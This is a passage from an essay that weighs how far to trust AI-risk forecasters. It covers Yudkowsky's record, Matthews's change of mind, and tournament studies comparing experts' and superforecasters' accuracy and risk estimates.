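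Ngo proposed weighting each person's view by how useful their advice has been, and giving each view the most influence over the decisions that matter most under that view. He thought calibration mattered less here than whether the person had noticed something others missed, because someone who is too sure of a danger often recommends the same work as someone who is moderately worried about it.

Yudkowsky's past advice has a mixed record. Ngo said its main effect was that people began technical work on alignment much earlier, and he expected Shah to agree that this was good. But in 1999 Yudkowsky wanted people to build superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived, advice that was tied to a mistaken belief about nanotechnology. Anyone who followed it would have hurried to create the technology that he now thinks will kill everyone.

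Ngo acknowledged that advice is harder to score than predictions, because we usually see the results of only one of the actions we might have taken. He also accepted that some advice conflicts too sharply for any compromise, but expected this to be rare, since a foundation can often divide its budget. Splitting the difference works for research grants, but it works less well for the proposal to halt AI development, because a halt that only a fifth of companies observe isn't a fifth as good as a complete one. Somebody has to judge whether the danger is great enough to justify a halt, which again requires estimating probabilities.

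### A former critic changes his mind

*The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews, 2026), published in April, takes Ngo's side of the argument. Matthews went to an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015 and was taken aback by how much people there talked about AI. He wrote an article for Vox saying he feared that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people. He now says he was obviously wrong, and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago "much, much more".

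Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He concluded that these institutions are worse at predicting the future than he had thought, or less interested in trying. He also admitted to a bias against anything that sounded like futurism.

Matthews's claim is more modest than the title suggests. He doesn't say he should have accepted anyone's exact estimate of the danger, and he points out that the people he met disagreed with each other. He is still extremely sceptical when he hears a forecast that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, but in 2015 he would have dismissed it outright. This is the kind of deference Ngo considered most valuable, since it affects which ideas Matthews will listen to and not how likely he thinks they are.

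Even so, Matthews's evidence has some weaknesses. He names three people he met at the conference. One went on to co-found Anthropic, one shaped the personality of its AI model, and one founded Redwood Research. He says he doesn't remember everyone he spoke to, and people who later became important are easier to remember. Two of the three hadn't yet begun working on AI safety full-time, and none of them helped write the original argument. Matthews also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. He discloses that he now works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long taken AI risk seriously.

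Readers replying on the Effective Altruism Forum distinguished being right about AI progress from having affected AI risk. One commenter doubted that the AI safety community had made much difference, because companies would have wanted reliable products anyway and films such as *The Terminator* had already made the danger familiar. Another had once thought it ludicrously optimistic to expect human-level AI by 2047. He now agreed that the community had been right about progress, but said its effect on risk was a different debate.

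Even if the community had predicted every advance since 2015, it could still be wrong about how dangerous AI will be once it surpasses people. Some of the early predictions of rapid progress also came from people who then helped to cause it, as Anthropic's founders did. One commenter suggested that early work on AI safety may have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and go faster, though he hadn't looked into the history closely. If he is right, the community helped to bring about what it predicted, and its correct predictions are weaker evidence of foresight.

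### Do accurate forecasters worry more about AI?

Matthews also cites predictions that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about how AI would develop in 2025. Both belong to the broad community he had criticised, and he calls their predictions very, very accurate. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Cotra came third and Wildeford fourteenth out of 421 people. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about scores on AI tests and much too pessimistic about revenue.

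Three-quarters of the 421 gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. As a group, they predicted AI's test scores well. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, for example, their median forecast was 40% and the best AI scored 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

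These results show that worried people can forecast AI progress well, but not that they do it better than people who aren't worried. Epoch AI did compare those who expected such an AI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and the two groups forecast about equally well. If a year's forecasts don't show which group is right about the next decade, they are unlikely to show who is right about extinction.

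The best direct test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to estimate dangers to humanity. Some were experts in relevant fields and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

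By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, so the Forecasting Research Institute could check whether the more accurate forecasters were more worried or less worried. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Forecasting skill may still make a difference, because the study could easily have missed a real connection. It had only 38 questions, on subjects as varied as hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and AI, so a good overall score is weak evidence that someone understands AI in particular. The experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall, which left little difference in skill to compare, and a simple rule that extended existing trends did better than the typical individual.

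The AI questions alone give a little support to the worried side. Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. Across four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%.

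On each of the four questions, the experts' probability for the actual outcome was between two and four times the superforecasters'. The outcomes aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. If we treat them as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to one. If they were independent, we could multiply the four ratios and get about 65 to one. Either way, this is evidence about how fast AI improves, and a person could expect fast progress and still think the result would be safe.

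Another finding from the tournament points in the opposite direction. Participants also had to predict one another's answers, as a test of whether they understood one another's views. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who predicted best put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who predicted worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This could mean that people who understand both sides tend to find the sceptics more convincing. It could also be that most people in a group give low estimates, so anyone who gives a high one and assumes that others agree will predict the group's answers badly.

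Short-term forecasts may never settle much of this disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project with 22 people, in which the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find the questions resolving by 2030 that would most change their minds. They expected one of the best questions to close the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. If they are right, we would learn little about whether to trust someone on extinction even if that person forecast the rest of this decade perfectly.

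### Should we defer to the repairers or the critics?

If Yudkowsky's record doesn't justify much deference about probabilities, we might defer instead to the people who repaired his argument, such as Carlsmith. They deserve most of the credit for the repaired version.

Building a better argument doesn't show that someone can predict the future, and Carlsmith warned readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. His big advantage over Yudkowsky is that we don't need to trust him as much. A reader who thinks he gave one of his steps too high or too low a probability can change it and recalculate the result, which isn't possible for someone who accepts "virtually 100%" on Yudkowsky's authority.

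We have similar reasons to trust the critics, and similar reasons to be cautious. Hanson was closer to the truth than Yudkowsky about computing power and data. But in the same debate he praised Cyc, a project that tried to give a computer common sense by having people write down facts and rules. Garfinkel considers Cyc a dead end, and he also thought Yudkowsky had been more reasonable than Hanson on some other points. Grace found real gaps in the argument, but one of the safe futures she described now looks less likely. Garfinkel did not claim that his own record was better than Yudkowsky's.

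Finding a flaw in an argument is some evidence of careful thinking. But a critic who rejects every argument will also reject the flawed ones, so we would want to know how many good arguments the critic has rejected. Critics and repairers who have publicly changed their minds, as Turner did about his own theorems, have at least shown that they respond to evidence.

A reader could defer to an average of many people's views instead of choosing one person. Garfinkel suggested giving a lot of weight to the average view of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk, though he warned that this group may overestimate the danger, because people who find the risk convincing are more likely to study it. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But averaging can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares,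 and nearly everyone in that tournament underestimated AI.

The result also depends on which average we use. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1.5%. Forecasters often prefer something like the geometric mean for very small probabilities, because the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million barely changes an ordinary average. Both figures are high enough to justify a great deal of work on AI safety, but a foundation deciding how much to take away from pandemic prevention would still have to choose between them, and no one yet has a track record good enough to guide that choice.
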